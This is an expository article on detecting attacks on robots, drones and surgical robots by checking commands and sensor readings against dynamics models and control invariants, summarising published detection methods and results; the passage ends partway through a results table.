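# Detecting attacks on robots from physical dynamics and control invariants

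## What a physical check compares, and why software checks are not enough

Physics-based attack detection looks for tampering in a robot or other machine by comparing its commands and sensor readings with the motion its body is capable of. A drone has inertia, an arm has mass and joint stops, and a vehicle cannot jump a metre sideways. An attacker can put any number into a forged command or reading, but the body still follows the laws of mechanics, so the forged number and the motion often disagree. Much of the early work concerned water plants, chemical reactors and power grids. The same methods apply to cars, drones, surgical robots and industrial arms because all of these use the same kind of feedback loop.

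### One turn of the control loop

A robot repeats a short control cycle many times a second. In a wheeled warehouse vehicle, for example, sensors measure position and speed, and software combines those readings with earlier ones into a state estimate, a best guess of where the vehicle is and how fast it is moving. The controller compares the estimate with where the vehicle should be and computes a command, such as a small acceleration. The motor drive converts the command into current, the motor turns the wheels, the vehicle moves, and the sensors measure again. A surgical robot has one millisecond for each cycle, according to *Safety-critical Cyber-physical Attacks*, a 2016 poster by Lin, Alemzadeh and colleagues.

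The command path runs from the operator or planner to the motors, and the observation path runs from the sensors back to the controller. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) describes tampering on both paths with four symbols. The controller issues a command *u*, and the motor applies *v*. The body's true condition is *z*, and the controller receives the reading *y*. When neither path is attacked, *v* = *u* and *y* = *z*. An attack on the command path makes *v* differ from *u*, and one on the observation path makes *y* differ from *z*. A compromised controller can leave both equations true while issuing a *u* that the correct control law would never have computed from *y*.

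*Cyber-Physical Systems Security Knowledge Area* (Cardenas, 2019) lists eight places where an attacker can interfere: the sensor, the link from sensor to controller, the controller, the link from controller to actuator (the motor or valve that does the work), the actuator, the physical body, the supervising computer that configures the controller, and the link to that computer. *Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems* (Lesi, Juliato and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes an attacker who has taken over the sensor's own processor, and can replace its readings, from one who is on another processor and can only add false messages beside the true ones. Adding messages is easy in most cars because the CAN bus, the network that connects their parts, has no built-in way to authenticate a sender.

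False data on one path soon affects the other. In a water-treatment testbed, Urbina and colleagues forged a level reading of 0.1 m for a tank that held 0.5 m. The controller was working correctly and gave the right command for the reading it received, so it started to fill the tank towards overflowing.

### Why software checks pass a false command

Ordinary security tools examine messages and programs. Encryption and authentication establish that a message came from a holder of the key and was not altered on the way. They don't help once the attacker is inside the controller, because the controller holds the key and will encrypt and sign the attacker's commands too. Cardenas notes this limit in the "bump in the wire", a box that engineers add at each end of an old, unprotected link to secure its traffic, which keeps out outsiders on the network but doesn't protect against a compromised endpoint.

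Syntax checks can miss a malicious command if it is correctly formatted. Changing a single bit in a packet of DNP3, a message format common in US power grids, can switch a circuit breaker from on to off, and as Lin and colleagues point out, the altered packet is as valid as the original. Similarly, changing a robot arm's joint angle from 30 degrees to 40 in a command can leave the command valid. Lin and colleagues also describe how malware can escape the surgical robot's software checks by altering a command after the software checks it but before it reaches the hardware.

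Malware scanners did poorly against Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010 that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. *Attacks Against Process Control Systems* (Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues, 2011) reports that the worm used four previously unknown software flaws, carried drivers signed with two stolen certificates, and hid its changes to the industrial controllers from anyone who inspected them.

Some attacks involve no malicious code. Ahmed and Zhou (2020), in *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security*, cite an experiment in which a sound signal confused a drone's gyroscope and made the drone crash. The sensor's electronics digitise the false rotation correctly and the software forwards it normally, so the attack breaks no rule that a network intrusion detector could enforce. The command path has the same weakness. Cardenas mentions electromagnetic interference strong enough to make a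 servo motor follow the attacker's signal.

The field rests on an argument that Cárdenas and colleagues drew from Stuxnet. Attackers may be able to hide how they got in, but they cannot hide their goal, because it is a physical effect. This holds only while some instrument still reports the effect. Stuxnet sent the control room false values that showed normal operation, and Urbina and colleagues observe that a monitor on the supervisory network, above the compromised controller, would have missed the attack. Physical checks also cannot detect an intruder who only steals data or waits without acting. They can detect an attack only once the robot starts to move wrongly or a sensor reading stops matching its motion.

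### State, model and residual

The state is the set of numbers which, together with the commands to come, is enough to predict the motion. For keeping a car in its lane, Lesi and colleagues use four: the distance from the lane's centre, the angle between car and lane, and the rates at which those two are changing. A dynamics model is the set of equations that carries the state forward by one step. Its common linear form is

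*x*ₖ₊₁ = *A x*ₖ + *B u*ₖ,  *y*ₖ = *C x*ₖ

where *x* is the state, *u* the command, *y* the reading and *k* the number of the step. *A* describes how the state develops by itself, *B* how commands push it, and *C* which parts of it the sensors pick up. Fuller versions add a noise term to each equation. Engineers take the numbers in *A*, *B* and *C* from mechanics, or fit them to recordings of the robot's inputs and outputs, which is system identification.

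Suppose the warehouse vehicle reports its position every 0.1 seconds. It is 10 m along an aisle, moving at 2 m/s, and the controller has commanded no change of speed. The model predicts that the next reading will be 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 10.2 m. If the reading is 11.0 m, the residual, which is the difference between measurement and prediction, is 0.8 m. The vehicle would have had to accelerate at 160 m/s², about sixteen times gravity, to cover that extra distance in one step, so either this reading is false or the previous one was. Lesi and colleagues make the same argument about a car travelling at 50 mph with a known throttle position. It cannot be travelling at 70 mph a moment later, and sensor noise cannot explain the difference either.

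A residual is never zero for long, even in a healthy robot, because sensors are noisy and models are approximate. The detector therefore needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm. With a threshold of 0.1 m, a reading of 11.0 m sets off the alarm and a reading of 10.25 m does not. The threshold can apply to each residual separately or to a statistic that adds up residuals over many steps. In the water plant, Urbina and colleagues kept an acid pump running after the command to stop, while its status signal showed that it had stopped. Only the test that added up residuals detected the attack.

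Forged commands usually take longer to detect than forged positions. Suppose the attacker changes the vehicle's command from zero acceleration to 3 m/s². After one step the vehicle is only 1.5 cm ahead of the prediction. If the model keeps predicting from the last state before the attack, the gap after *t* seconds is 1.5*t*² metres, which passes the 0.1 m threshold between the second and third readings. The alarm comes at 0.3 seconds, when the vehicle has covered more than 0.7 m. A detector that restarts its prediction from every new reading of position and speed would never measure a position error above 1.5 cm, but it would measure a speed error of 0.3 m/s at each step. Which quantity the detector compares and where its prediction starts can therefore matter as much as the threshold.

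The detection delay is the time from the start of an attack to the alarm, 0.3 second in this example. *Physical Invariant Based Attack Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2021 survey by Akowuah and Kong, compares this delay with a detection deadline. The alarm has to come before the vehicle hits something, and a later one is no more useful than none. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of attack-free decisions, runs or hours that raise an alarm, and it means little without its unit, since a robot may make ten or a thousand decisions a second. Neither rate is informative without the other because, as Urbina and colleagues remark, a detector that never raises an alarm has no false alarms, and one that raises an alarm at every step detects every attack.

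### Limits, models and expected paths

The simplest physical check compares a value with a fixed limit on joint angle, speed or motor current. It takes little computation and needs no model, but it accepts any value inside the limit, even an implausible one. In a 50 m aisle, for example, it would accept a false position reading of 11.0 m. Lin and colleagues report that the hard torque limit on a surgical robot's motors cannot detect altered commands that stay below it and still move the arm unsafely. Checking only the present state can also detect a problem too late. A joint at 85 degrees, turning at 100 degrees per second, is inside a 90-degree limit but will reach it in 0.05 seconds. The survey by Urbina and colleagues includes one remedy, applying the limit to the predicted state, but this requires a dynamics model.

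Checking for consistency with a dynamics model can detect a physically impossible jump, but it can miss a false command that the robot carries out faithfully. Whether it does depends largely on where the monitor reads the command. If the attacker alters the command after that point, the monitor predicts motion from the original command, the vehicle moves differently, and the residual grows. If the monitor receives the altered command, its prediction matches the vehicle's motion, and the residual stays near zero even as the vehicle drives into a shelf. Models also raise false alarms. Lesi and colleagues expect them from side wind and sloping roads, which push a car in ways that a simple model omits. Akowuah and Kong add potholes, which can briefly distort a speed sensor's readings.

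A vehicle can drive normally but to the wrong place, so the monitor also needs a check against the expected path, which compares the motion with the planned route or task. Urbina and colleagues describe a related check, in which a redundant copy of the controller takes in the same readings and tests whether the transmitted command matches the one the control law would give. Such relations, which hold only while the robot follows both physics and its own controller, are called control invariants. Lesi and colleagues extend this idea by treating the controller as a second dynamical system with its own residual. The pattern of residuals from the body and controller then helps locate the attack as well as detect it.

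Path checks assume that the plan is correct. If an attacker alters the plan before the monitor reads it, the robot follows the wrong path and the monitor accepts it. The checks also need true position readings, because a spoofed sensor can report that the vehicle is on its route when it is metres away. Finally, the expected path has to allow for legitimate detours, such as swerving around a person, and an attacker can divert the robot within that allowance without being detected.

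### From broken parts to adversaries

Engineers developed this arithmetic to detect equipment failures. *A survey of design methods for failure detection in dynamic systems* (1975) covered statistical tests on filter innovations, which are the residuals of an estimator such as the Kalman filter. Such an estimator combines a model's prediction with noisy measurements. Chow and Willsky's *Analytical redundancy and the design of robust failure detection systems* (1984) divided the work into generating a residual and then deciding whether it indicates a failure. The later attack detectors use the same two stages.

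Analytical redundancy checks a sensor against a value computed from other measurements instead of against a spare sensor. An aircraft can compare two altimeters, or it can carry one and check it against the rate of climb computed from its airspeed and the angle of its flight path. At 100 m/s and 3 degrees, the aircraft should gain about 5 m every second, so an altimeter that disagrees is suspect. As Lesi and colleagues note, the method adds little work, because designers already need a model of the system to build the controller, and running it takes a few multiplications and additions per step.

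Cardenas writes that protections against faults generally assume failures are independent and not malicious. Two altimeters rarely break in the same way at the same moment, but one attack can strike both. Akowuah and Kong imagine an attacker who makes all of a car's speed sensors report 5 mph, so that they agree but are all wrong. Sensors that work on different physical principles are harder to fool together because each requires its own equipment and technique. Urbina and colleagues found that the backup controllers at each stage of the water plant neither prevented nor detected their attacks.

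Unlike a broken part, an attacker may also know the detector's model and shape false data to fit it. This is called a stealthy attack, and it limits every method of this kind. Urbina and colleagues therefore distrust detection rates that researchers obtain by feeding random values into a sensor. Fault detection has dealt with random errors for decades, and catching all of them is poor evidence that a method will catch someone who is trying to avoid the alarm.

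An alarm does not identify its cause. Lin and colleagues point out that a sudden jump of a surgical arm can come from a forged torque command, a mechanical failure or an operator's mistake, and the jump does not show where an attacker got in. Akowuah and Kong want detectors to separate faults from attacks because the remedies differ, and a worn sensor may only need replacing. Abshari and Sridhar (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, consider this distinction often impractical during live monitoring. It may not matter much for the first response, since a dangerous motion needs one whatever its cause, but it matters before the robot returns to work because replacing a sensor would not remove an intruder.

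### What has to remain honest

All of these checks assume that at least one relevant channel is uncompromised. Suppose the attacker controls both the commands that reach the motors and the readings that come back. The attacker can then run a copy of the dynamics model on the controller's original command and return the reading that the model predicts, with a little noise added. The residual looks normal at every step while the robot does something else. Urbina and colleagues conclude that a detector can do nothing against an attacker who controls enough of both paths.

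They also examine which components must be trustworthy when the monitor sits on the wires between the controller and the field devices. If any two of the controller, the sensors and the actuators are uncompromised, the monitor can detect an attack on the third. Uncompromised sensors alone are usually enough, because the effects of tampering appear in their readings. The exception is the zero-dynamics attack, a particular sequence of false actuator inputs that changes the state without affecting the readings, but most practical systems are not vulnerable to it. Neither an uncompromised controller alone nor uncompromised actuators alone are enough, because false readings can make a harmful command look justified, and the actuators will carry it out.

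The uncompromised channel also has to carry information about the motion being checked. An uncompromised wheel encoder helps check where the vehicle is, but an uncompromised battery thermometer does not. A camera on the warehouse wall also helps, and it bypasses the robot's own electronics. The detector needs protection as well. Lesi and colleagues criticise designs that run the detector on the controller's own processor, because an attacker who takes over one can take over the other. They attach theirs to the network instead. A compromised controller then cannot simply switch the detector off, but the detector still relies on network messages, which may include forged ones.

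## Screening surgical robot commands before they reach the motors

A monitor that detects a false command only from the resulting motion reacts late, as the warehouse vehicle's did. A delay of a few milliseconds can be too long when a robot is operating inside a patient, so some researchers use predictive screening, which checks each command before it reaches the motors. The monitor computes the motion the command would cause and blocks the command if that motion is dangerous.

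In *Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots* (2016), Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues tested command screening on the RAVEN II, an open-source research robot with two cable-driven arms. A surgeon operates it from a console that may be in another room or city.

### The gap between check and use

The console sends the RAVEN II small increments of position and orientation. The control software calculates the joint and motor positions needed to make that movement. A PID controller then computes a torque for each motor from the difference between its desired and actual positions, the accumulation of that difference over time, and its rate of change. The software sends these torques as numbers to interface boards, which convert them into electrical signals for the motors. Encoders send back the motors' new positions.

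As a built-in safeguard, the robot's software compared each motor command with a fixed limit just before sending it. If the command exceeded the limit, the software stopped sending a periodic heartbeat signal to a separate safety processor, which put the robot into an emergency stop.

Alemzadeh and colleagues found two weaknesses in this arrangement. The fixed limit let through any harmful command that stayed below it. The check also ran in the control software, and the interface boards did not verify the commands they received, so a command could be changed after it passed the check and before it reached the motor. Security engineers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. When the researchers altered commands in that gap, the arms jumped a few millimetres within a few milliseconds. In a few trials the jump broke the robot's cables.

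They also altered the surgeon's inputs after the software had received them but before it computed any torques. This attack does not depend on the gap, because the resulting torque can pass the limit check.

### Predicting one step ahead

The detector intercepts the motor command after the software has issued it and feeds it to a dynamics model. The model consists of two sets of second-order differential equations, one for the motors and one for the joints. "Second-order" means that they give accelerations, as Newton's law does. For a single joint, an equation of this kind has the form

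*J q̈* = *τ* − *b q̇* − *g*(*q*)

where *q* is the joint angle, *q̇* its velocity, *q̈* its acceleration, *J* the inertia, *τ* the torque from the motor, *b* a friction coefficient and *g*(*q*) the pull of gravity. Alemzadeh and colleagues took the masses, inertias and centres of mass from the robot's design drawings, and tuned the other coefficients by hand until the model's path ran close to the real one.

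To predict the next state, the detector computes the acceleration and moves everything forward by one cycle of length *h* = 1 ms:

*q̇*ₖ₊₁ = *q̇*ₖ + *h q̈*ₖ,  *q*ₖ₊₁ = *q*ₖ + *h q̇*ₖ

This is Euler's method, the simplest way to solve such equations numerically. One step took 0.011 ms on average, about 1% of the cycle. The more elaborate fourth-order Runge–Kutta method took 0.032 ms and was no more accurate overall. The researchers also saved time by modelling only the three joints that position the instrument: the shoulder, the elbow and the slide that pushes the tool in and out. The other four mainly turn the instrument. A later review, *Challenges and Opportunities in Detection of Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Attacks* by Lin, Alemzadeh and colleagues, recommends such simplification wherever a full physical model is too slow for live monitoring. Surgical robots need it more than most machines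 because their control cycle lasts only about a millisecond, whereas a power grid can take from hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds to deliver a measurement or command.

The detector is meant to stop any command that would make the instrument's tip jump by more than 1 mm within 1–2 ms, which is a speed of 0.5 to 1 m/s. Expert surgeons helped to set this target. The detector tests the predicted motor acceleration, motor velocity and joint velocity rather than the tip's position directly, and it raises an alarm only when all three are abnormal.

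Testing rates of change exposes an abnormal torque earlier than testing positions, because in the equations above a new torque changes the velocity in the first step but the position only in the second. The model's positions were also too inaccurate for a 1 mm test. In ten runs alongside the robot, they were off by an average of 1.0 and 1.4 degrees in the rotating joints and 1.3 mm in the sliding one. Most of that error builds up over many steps, so the change predicted for a single step contains much less of it.

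Alemzadeh and colleagues set each threshold between the 99.8th and 99.9th percentiles of the values from 600 fault-free runs of the model along two trajectories, so that a few outliers would not inflate it. If these are percentiles of single control steps, normal motion would cross each threshold once or twice a second, which helps explain why the detector requires all three variables to cross their thresholds together. This requirement filters out noise in any one estimate, but it helps less with fast, legitimate movements, because the motor pulls the joint through a cable and their velocities rise together. Two trajectories are also a small sample of how surgeons move.

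After an alarm, the detector can hold the arm in its last safe state or trigger an emergency stop, though an emergency stop during an operation may itself harm the patient. To prevent commands from being changed after they are checked, Alemzadeh and colleagues would run the prediction as close to the motors as possible. The last processor before the RAVEN II's motor controllers is a small 8-bit chip that might not be able to handle the equations, so they suggest adding a separate, trusted hardware module.

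### How many jumps it caught

The researchers simulated 1,925 runs with altered user inputs and 1,361 with altered torques, and compared the new detector with the robot's built-in checks.

| Altered signal | Detector | Jumps detected | False positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User inputs | Dynamics model | 89.8% | 12.4% | 88.0% |
| User inputs | Built-in checks | 53.3% | 7.7% | 84.6% |
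| Torques | Dynamics model | 99.8% | 11.8% | 92.0% |
| Torques | Built-in checks | 81.0% | 4.6% | 90.7% |

With altered inputs, the dynamics model caught 152 jumps that the built-in checks missed, and the checks caught 13 that the model missed. With altered torques, the model caught 84 jumps that the built-in checks missed. The percentages imply that about 380 of the altered-input runs and 445 of the altered-torque runs contained a jump. Together, the two detectors would therefore have caught about 93% of the jumps from altered inputs.

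The table doesn't show when each method detected a jump. The built-in checks detected it only once the arm was too far off course for the PID controller to bring it back, while the model could raise an alarm before the motor moved.

That advantage came with more false positives. By the same arithmetic, about 190 of the model's roughly 530 alarms in the altered-input runs came without a jump. All of the runs simulated an attack, so these alarms seem to have been about tampering that moved the tip too little to count as a jump. A surgical team might well want to know about such tampering. Because the figures are shares of attack runs, they do not show how often the detector would interrupt ordinary surgery.

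A torque injection of 2–4 ms could make a motor's velocity jump, but the controller corrected the error in the next cycles and the arm stayed where it was. Small errors had no effect on the robot's state unless they lasted for more than 64 ms. Inertia accounts for part of this. Without correction, a constant extra torque moves the arm a distance that grows with the square of time, so 64 ms of it moves the arm 256 times as far as 4 ms. An attacker therefore has to inject large values or keep injecting, and either makes detection more likely. Even so, with carefully chosen values, an attacker had a chance of causing a jump with an injection of 2–16 ms that the robot's built-in checks would miss.

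Much of the evidence is simulated because thousands of real jumps would have wrecked the robot. Alemzadeh and colleagues repeated representative injections on the real arm to confirm that it behaved like the model. But the thresholds also came from runs of the model, and the same equations seem to have produced both the simulated motion and the detector's predictions. If so, the tests left out much of the prediction error that a stretched cable or contact with tissue would add, and the detection and false-positive rates are probably optimistic.

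The screening also targets only dangerous jumps. A false command that moves the tip at 10 mm/s is far slower than such a jump, but it takes the instrument a centimetre off course in one second. The surgeon may notice and correct for it, but a dynamics model cannot distinguish an unwanted movement from a wanted one at the same speed.

### Judging a motion by the gesture under way

A velocity limit would not stop a grasper from opening too early and dropping its load on the way to a container, because opening is a gentle movement. The same movement is correct once the grasper is over the container. Yasar and Alemzadeh (2020), in *Real-Time Context-aware Detection of Unsafe Events in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, built a monitor that first identifies the current surgical gesture and then checks for errors typical of that gesture. A gesture is a short, purposeful step, such as positioning the needle,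 pushing it through tissue or passing it from one instrument to the other.

The monitor uses neural networks in two stages. The first identifies the surgical gesture from the robot's kinematics (the position, orientation, speed and grip of its instruments). The second uses a network trained only on that gesture's errors to classify the motion as safe or unsafe. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (Yasar, Evans and Alemzadeh, 2019) presented an earlier version that used safety constraints specific to each subtask, but tested it on only one task, the removal of damaged tissue, with a few trials by non-experts.

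Yasar and Alemzadeh used two tasks for the 2020 monitor. The first was suturing, with 39 recordings from JIGSAWS, a public dataset of surgeons practising on a bench-top model with a da Vinci robot. They used the videos to label 144 of 793 gestures as erroneous. These were human mistakes, such as needing several attempts to position the needle, and involved no attack.

In the second task, a simulated RAVEN II had to carry a block and drop it into a receptacle. The researchers made 651 injections that altered the grasper's angle and the instrument's position. Of these, 392 made the robot drop the block and 106 stopped it from letting go. The effect of a given grasper angle depended on context. Holding the grasper at 0.3–0.8 radians for 65–90% of the trajectory prevented the release in 94 of 96 runs. Holding it at the same angles for 55–70% of the trajectory caused a failure in 2 of 72 runs,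 because the grasper was free again in time to let go.

Yasar and Alemzadeh compared their monitor with a single network without information about gestures. The F1 score in the table combines the share of errors a monitor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen unsafe motion higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is chance.

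| Task | Monitor | F1 | AUC | Average time of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suturing | With gestures | 0.76 | 0.81 | 57 ms after the error |
| Suturing | Without gestures | 0.72 | 0.71 | 221 ms before the error |
| Block transfer | With gestures | 0.88 | 0.86 | 1,693 ms after the error |
| Block transfer | Without gestures | 0.73 | 0.74 | 457 ms after the error |

Knowing the gesture made the monitor more accurate but slower, because it has to recognise the gesture before it can look for errors in it. The computation itself took only 2–3 ms. Detection times varied widely, with a standard deviation of about one second in suturing and more than five seconds in block transfer, and the monitor detected 44% of erroneous suturing gestures and 28% of erroneous block-transfer gestures early. But because it is late on average, it cannot replace the 2016 detector. It is better suited to warning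 the surgeon, or to limiting the damage from an error that lasts for several seconds.

False alarms would be a serious problem in that role too. Even when the researchers supplied the correct gesture boundaries, the best suturing networks caught 76% of unsafe windows and flagged 27% of safe ones, with each window lasting only a sixth of a second. Performance also varied between gestures. The AUC was 0.93 for pulling the suture and for passing the needle, but 0.50, no better than guessing, for positioning the needle.

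The monitor has a further weakness as a security measure, because it learns what is normal from kinematic data, and Yasar and Alemzadeh left its robustness to maliciously altered data for later work. Zhang, Afroze and colleagues argue in *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* (2026) that both the 2016 detector and the 2020 monitor miss tampering with data on its way back from the robot's sensors.

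### Later surgical monitors

Surgical recordings contain few errors for a network to learn from. In *Runtime Detection of Executional Errors in Robot-Assisted Surgery*, Li, Hutchinson and Alemzadeh (2022) made more use of a small dataset by training a Siamese network on pairs of motion segments. Its two identical networks process the segments side by side, and it learns to tell whether one is erroneous and the other normal. During monitoring, it compares the new motion with every normal example from training and takes a majority vote. When trained on one gesture at a time, with data from suturing and needle passing combined, it reached an F1 score of 0.95, against 0.87 for a single network. The advantage disappeared when the training data came from only one gesture in one task. The recordings also had hand-labelled gestures, whereas a monitor in an operating theatre would have to infer the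 gestures and would sometimes be wrong.

The most recent successor, *Real-Time Multimodal Activity-Aware Error Detection in Robot-Assisted Surgery* (Roodabeh, Li and Alemzadeh, 2026), adds video, combining camera images and kinematics with short written descriptions of gestures and their associated errors. This combination reached an F1 score of 0.760 on JIGSAWS, compared with 0.745 without the kinematics and 0.719 for a network that used images alone. The Siamese network scored 0.70 on the same dataset without gesture or task information. That is consistent with the earlier 0.95, which came from networks trained separately for each gesture, and the difference shows how much the earlier result depended on knowing the gesture.

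Roodabeh and colleagues also tested their method on SAR-RARP50, a set of videos from real operations. It has no kinematic data, so the monitor had to rely on images and text. The F1 score was 0.746, compared with 0.640 for the best earlier method they tested. Accuracy was only 62%, and a program that always answered "no error" would do nearly as well, because about 60% of the windows contain no error. The monitor needs about 36 ms to process a two-second window, and in these tests a new window began every 1.2 seconds.

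The 2026 method detects surgeons' technical errors and was not tested on attacks. Video could still help security because a forged encoder reading does not change the picture, as long as the attacker has not also compromised the camera. In slides from 2026, Alemzadeh shows the dynamics model, anomaly detection and context-aware error detection as parts of one safety engine with automatic recovery. The combination makes sense because a dynamics model can stop a jump within a millisecond, and a gesture monitor can catch slower mistakes that stay within physical limits.

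### Tamper detection in two-way teleoperation

The RAVEN II's console sends movements to the robot, and the surgeon watches the result on a screen. In two-way, or bilateral, teleoperation, the remote robot also sends back positions and forces, so the operator can feel when it touches something. An attacker on the network can then use a false position to move the remote robot, or a false force to push the operator's hand, which changes the next command.

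An attacker can also make the loop unstable, and even damage the robots, by changing the content of the messages. *Content Modification Attacks on Networked Robotic Systems*, a dissertation supervised by Nikhil Chopra, derives such an attack from the system's storage function, a mathematical measure of the energy stored in the connected robots.

Kubo (2018), in *Detection and Mitigation of False Data Injection Attacks for Secure Interactive Networked Control Systems*, proposed placing a detector, called a tamper detection observer, at each end of the link. Each direction has two communication channels carrying the same kind of data. The observer compares the actual robot's position with that of a robot model, and a path selector uses the result to choose which channel to use. If one channel is under attack, the robots can keep operating on data from the other, which avoids an emergency stop.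 Kubo tested this only in simulation.

A dynamics model can predict how a robot will respond to a command, but it cannot predict where the operator's hand will go next, so a plausible false command may look like the operator changed their mind. The second channel exposes the false command by providing another copy to compare it with. But comparing two copies only shows that they differ, so the selector must use the model to determine which one is false.

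A difference in delay between the two channels can make the compared positions differ even without an attack. If the operator's hand moves at 100 mm/s and one channel is 20 ms slower than the other, the positions differ by 2 mm. A threshold wide enough to allow for this also lets an attacker alter the position by up to 2 mm without being detected. *Effects of Time Delays on Observer-based Cyberattack Detection in Interactive Networked Control Systems* (2019) examines how such differences in delay affect the tamper detection observer.

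A simpler, one-way version has experimental support. Yamada, Hoshino and Kubo (2019), in *Detection of data tampering attacks using redundant network paths with different delays*, sent commands from a controller to an actuator over three paths and compared three ways of choosing among them. The system remained stable when one path carried false data, although each method had drawbacks. The experiments did not include a human operator who feels the robot's forces, so they do not show that the full two-way loop would stay stable.

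Redundant network channels, like duplicate sensors, don't help if one attack reaches them all. An attacker inside the receiving computer can also alter the data after they arrive. On the RAVEN II, Alemzadeh and colleagues altered the surgeon's inputs after the control software had received them. Extra channels would not have revealed that attack, but a dynamics model near the motors could still detect the resulting jump.

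Other designs need no second channel. The dissertation on content modification combines a physics-based check with encoding at the sender and decoding at the receiver, and tests its methods in simulations and experiments. An attacker who alters a message without knowing the code will probably produce a value that, once decoded, no longer fits the robot's motion. *Control of Bilateral Teleoperation Systems with Observer-Based Detection of Data Injection Attack* (2024) uses a high-gain observer, an estimator that reacts strongly to any difference between its prediction and the measurement, and proves that the whole system remains stable with the observer in place. The strong reaction reveals false data quickly but also amplifies sensor noise, so the threshold has to be higher. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of remotely controlled walking robots, still ranks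 real-time detection of false data in such loops as a high-priority gap, partly because an attacker who knows the system well enough can sometimes leave no residual.

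## Checking drones and ground vehicles against a model of their own behaviour

An autonomous drone or rover is easier to predict than a surgeon's hand because its software computes the motor commands by a fixed rule. A monitor with a model of that rule and the vehicle's mechanics can calculate how the vehicle should respond to a target such as "roll 10 degrees to the left" and compare that with the sensor readings.

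Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, built such a monitor and introduced the term "control invariant" for the relation it checks. They assumed an attacker outside the vehicle who can distort its sensor readings, motor signals or stored controller settings, for example with sound, radio or heat, but cannot get into the control program.

### One model for the body and the controller

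The monitor uses the standard linear equations

*x*′ = *A x* + *B u*,  *y* = *C x* + *D u*

where *x*′ is the next state. The equations resemble those for the warehouse vehicle, but *u* is no longer the command to the motors. It is the target that the navigation software gives the controller, and *y* is the vehicle's response, such as its roll angle (its sideways tilt). The matrices therefore describe the whole chain from target to motion, including the controller's corrections along the way.

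Fitting begins with a template, a set of equations whose coefficients are still unknown. Part of the template describes the robot's body. For a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, textbook mechanics gives the equations for thrust, gravity and air resistance, and relates each rotation to differences between the rotor speeds. All quadrotors share these equations and differ only in numbers such as mass and arm length, but rovers need a different template. The other part describes the controller. Real flight controllers are complicated and their source code may be unavailable, so Choi and colleagues treat each one as a PID controller, the type that drives the RAVEN II's motors. They argue that the resulting errors are small compared with those an attack causes. This would be harder to argue if a neural network computed the motor commands.

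To find the coefficients, the researchers had each vehicle carry out 20 random but realistic missions and recorded its targets and responses. A system identification program then chose the values that best reproduced the recordings, which took less than a minute. For one drone they checked how much data this required, and the model stopped improving after about five missions. The result for the roll angle of that drone, a 3DR IRIS+ quadrotor, was

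*x*₁′ = 0.9884 *x*₁ − 0.0493 *x*₂ − 0.0242 *x*₃ + 0.0025 *u*

*x*₂′ = 0.0025 *x*₁ + 0.9999 *x*₂

*x*₃′ = 0.0025 *x*₂ + *x*₃

*y* = 1.8651 *x*₁ + 16.8655 *x*₂ + 10.0631 *x*₃

The three internal variables have no simple physical names, but the equations are easy to check. If the target stays constant, *x*₁ and *x*₂ decay to zero and the roll settles at about 1.04 times the target, so a command to roll 10 degrees should end at about 10.4 degrees. A reading of 25 degrees long after that command would mean that the sensor is wrong, the motor isn't following commands, the controller has been altered, or a disturbance is acting that the model leaves out.

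The fitted model depends on the control software as much as on the airframe. Choi and colleagues used a model of an IRIS+ running PX4, an open-source autopilot, to predict the behaviour of an IRIS+ running a different autopilot, ArduCopter. The errors were substantial, although the airframe was the same. A software update that changes the controller may therefore require refitting the model, and so may a heavier payload.

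The checking code has to run inside the vehicle's control loop, but manufacturers may supply only a compiled program. Choi and colleagues found the loop by counting function calls. In ArduCopter, one function ran 87,658 times while the function that called it ran once. They located the roll angle and other variables by looking for memory addresses whose values rose and fell with the model's, and then inserted a jump from the loop to the checking code.

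### Averaging the error over a window

Within each monitoring window, the model runs on the targets alone. It takes no sensor readings, so a false reading cannot pull the prediction towards itself. At step *n* of the window, the monitor computes the mean squared error so far:

*E*ₙ = [(*y*₁ − *ŷ*₁)² + … + (*y*ₙ − *ŷ*ₙ)²] / *n*

where *y* is the measured response and *ŷ* the predicted one. If *E*ₙ exceeds the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm immediately, without waiting for the window to end. If the window ends quietly, the monitor clears the total and restarts the model from the vehicle's current state. Otherwise small modelling errors would pile up until they looked like an attack.

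The length of the window depends on how far the simplified model lags behind the real vehicle. The model may finish the same turn a little later than the vehicle, and comparing the two at a single moment would then show a large error. Choi and colleagues measured this lag with dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition that lines up two recordings of the same word spoken at different speeds. They set the window to the largest time shift in the training missions, and the threshold to the largest error that built up in any such window.

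For the IRIS+ with ArduCopter, this gave a window of 2.6 seconds and a threshold of 91. The researchers describe the threshold as 91 degrees, but their algorithm compares squared errors. If the roll angle is in degrees, the monitor accepts any constant gap up to √91, or about 9.5 degrees. A level drone that tips by 9.5 degrees accelerates sideways at about 1.6 m/s², so this is a noticeable error. The same calculation gives tighter limits for other vehicles: 3.7 degrees for a 3DR Solo and 4.5 degrees for a drone the researchers built themselves.

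The delay also depends on when in the window the attack starts. A 30-degree error in the first step raises an alarm at once, because the average squared error is then 900, above the threshold of 91. If the same error starts after two seconds of zero error, the earlier zeros lower the average, and it has to last 0.22 seconds before the average passes 91.

### Large attacks, quickly detected

Choi and colleagues tested 11 combinations of vehicle and control software, five on four real vehicles and the rest in simulators. The monitor raised no false alarms when each combination carried out 20 new missions without an attack, though 20 missions are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. In 20 further missions for each combination, the monitor detected every attack, after 0.2 seconds on average. The checks slowed the control program by less than 2.3%.

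The researchers simulated the attacks with extra code that changed the sensor readings, motor signals or controller settings, rather than physically, such as by aiming a loudspeaker at a gyroscope. They described six cases on two of the real vehicles in more detail and gave the delay for five of them.

| Vehicle | Attack | Delay before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS+ drone | False readings from the inertial sensors | 0.1 s |
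| IRIS+ drone | Constant value in place of one motor's signal | 0.1 s |
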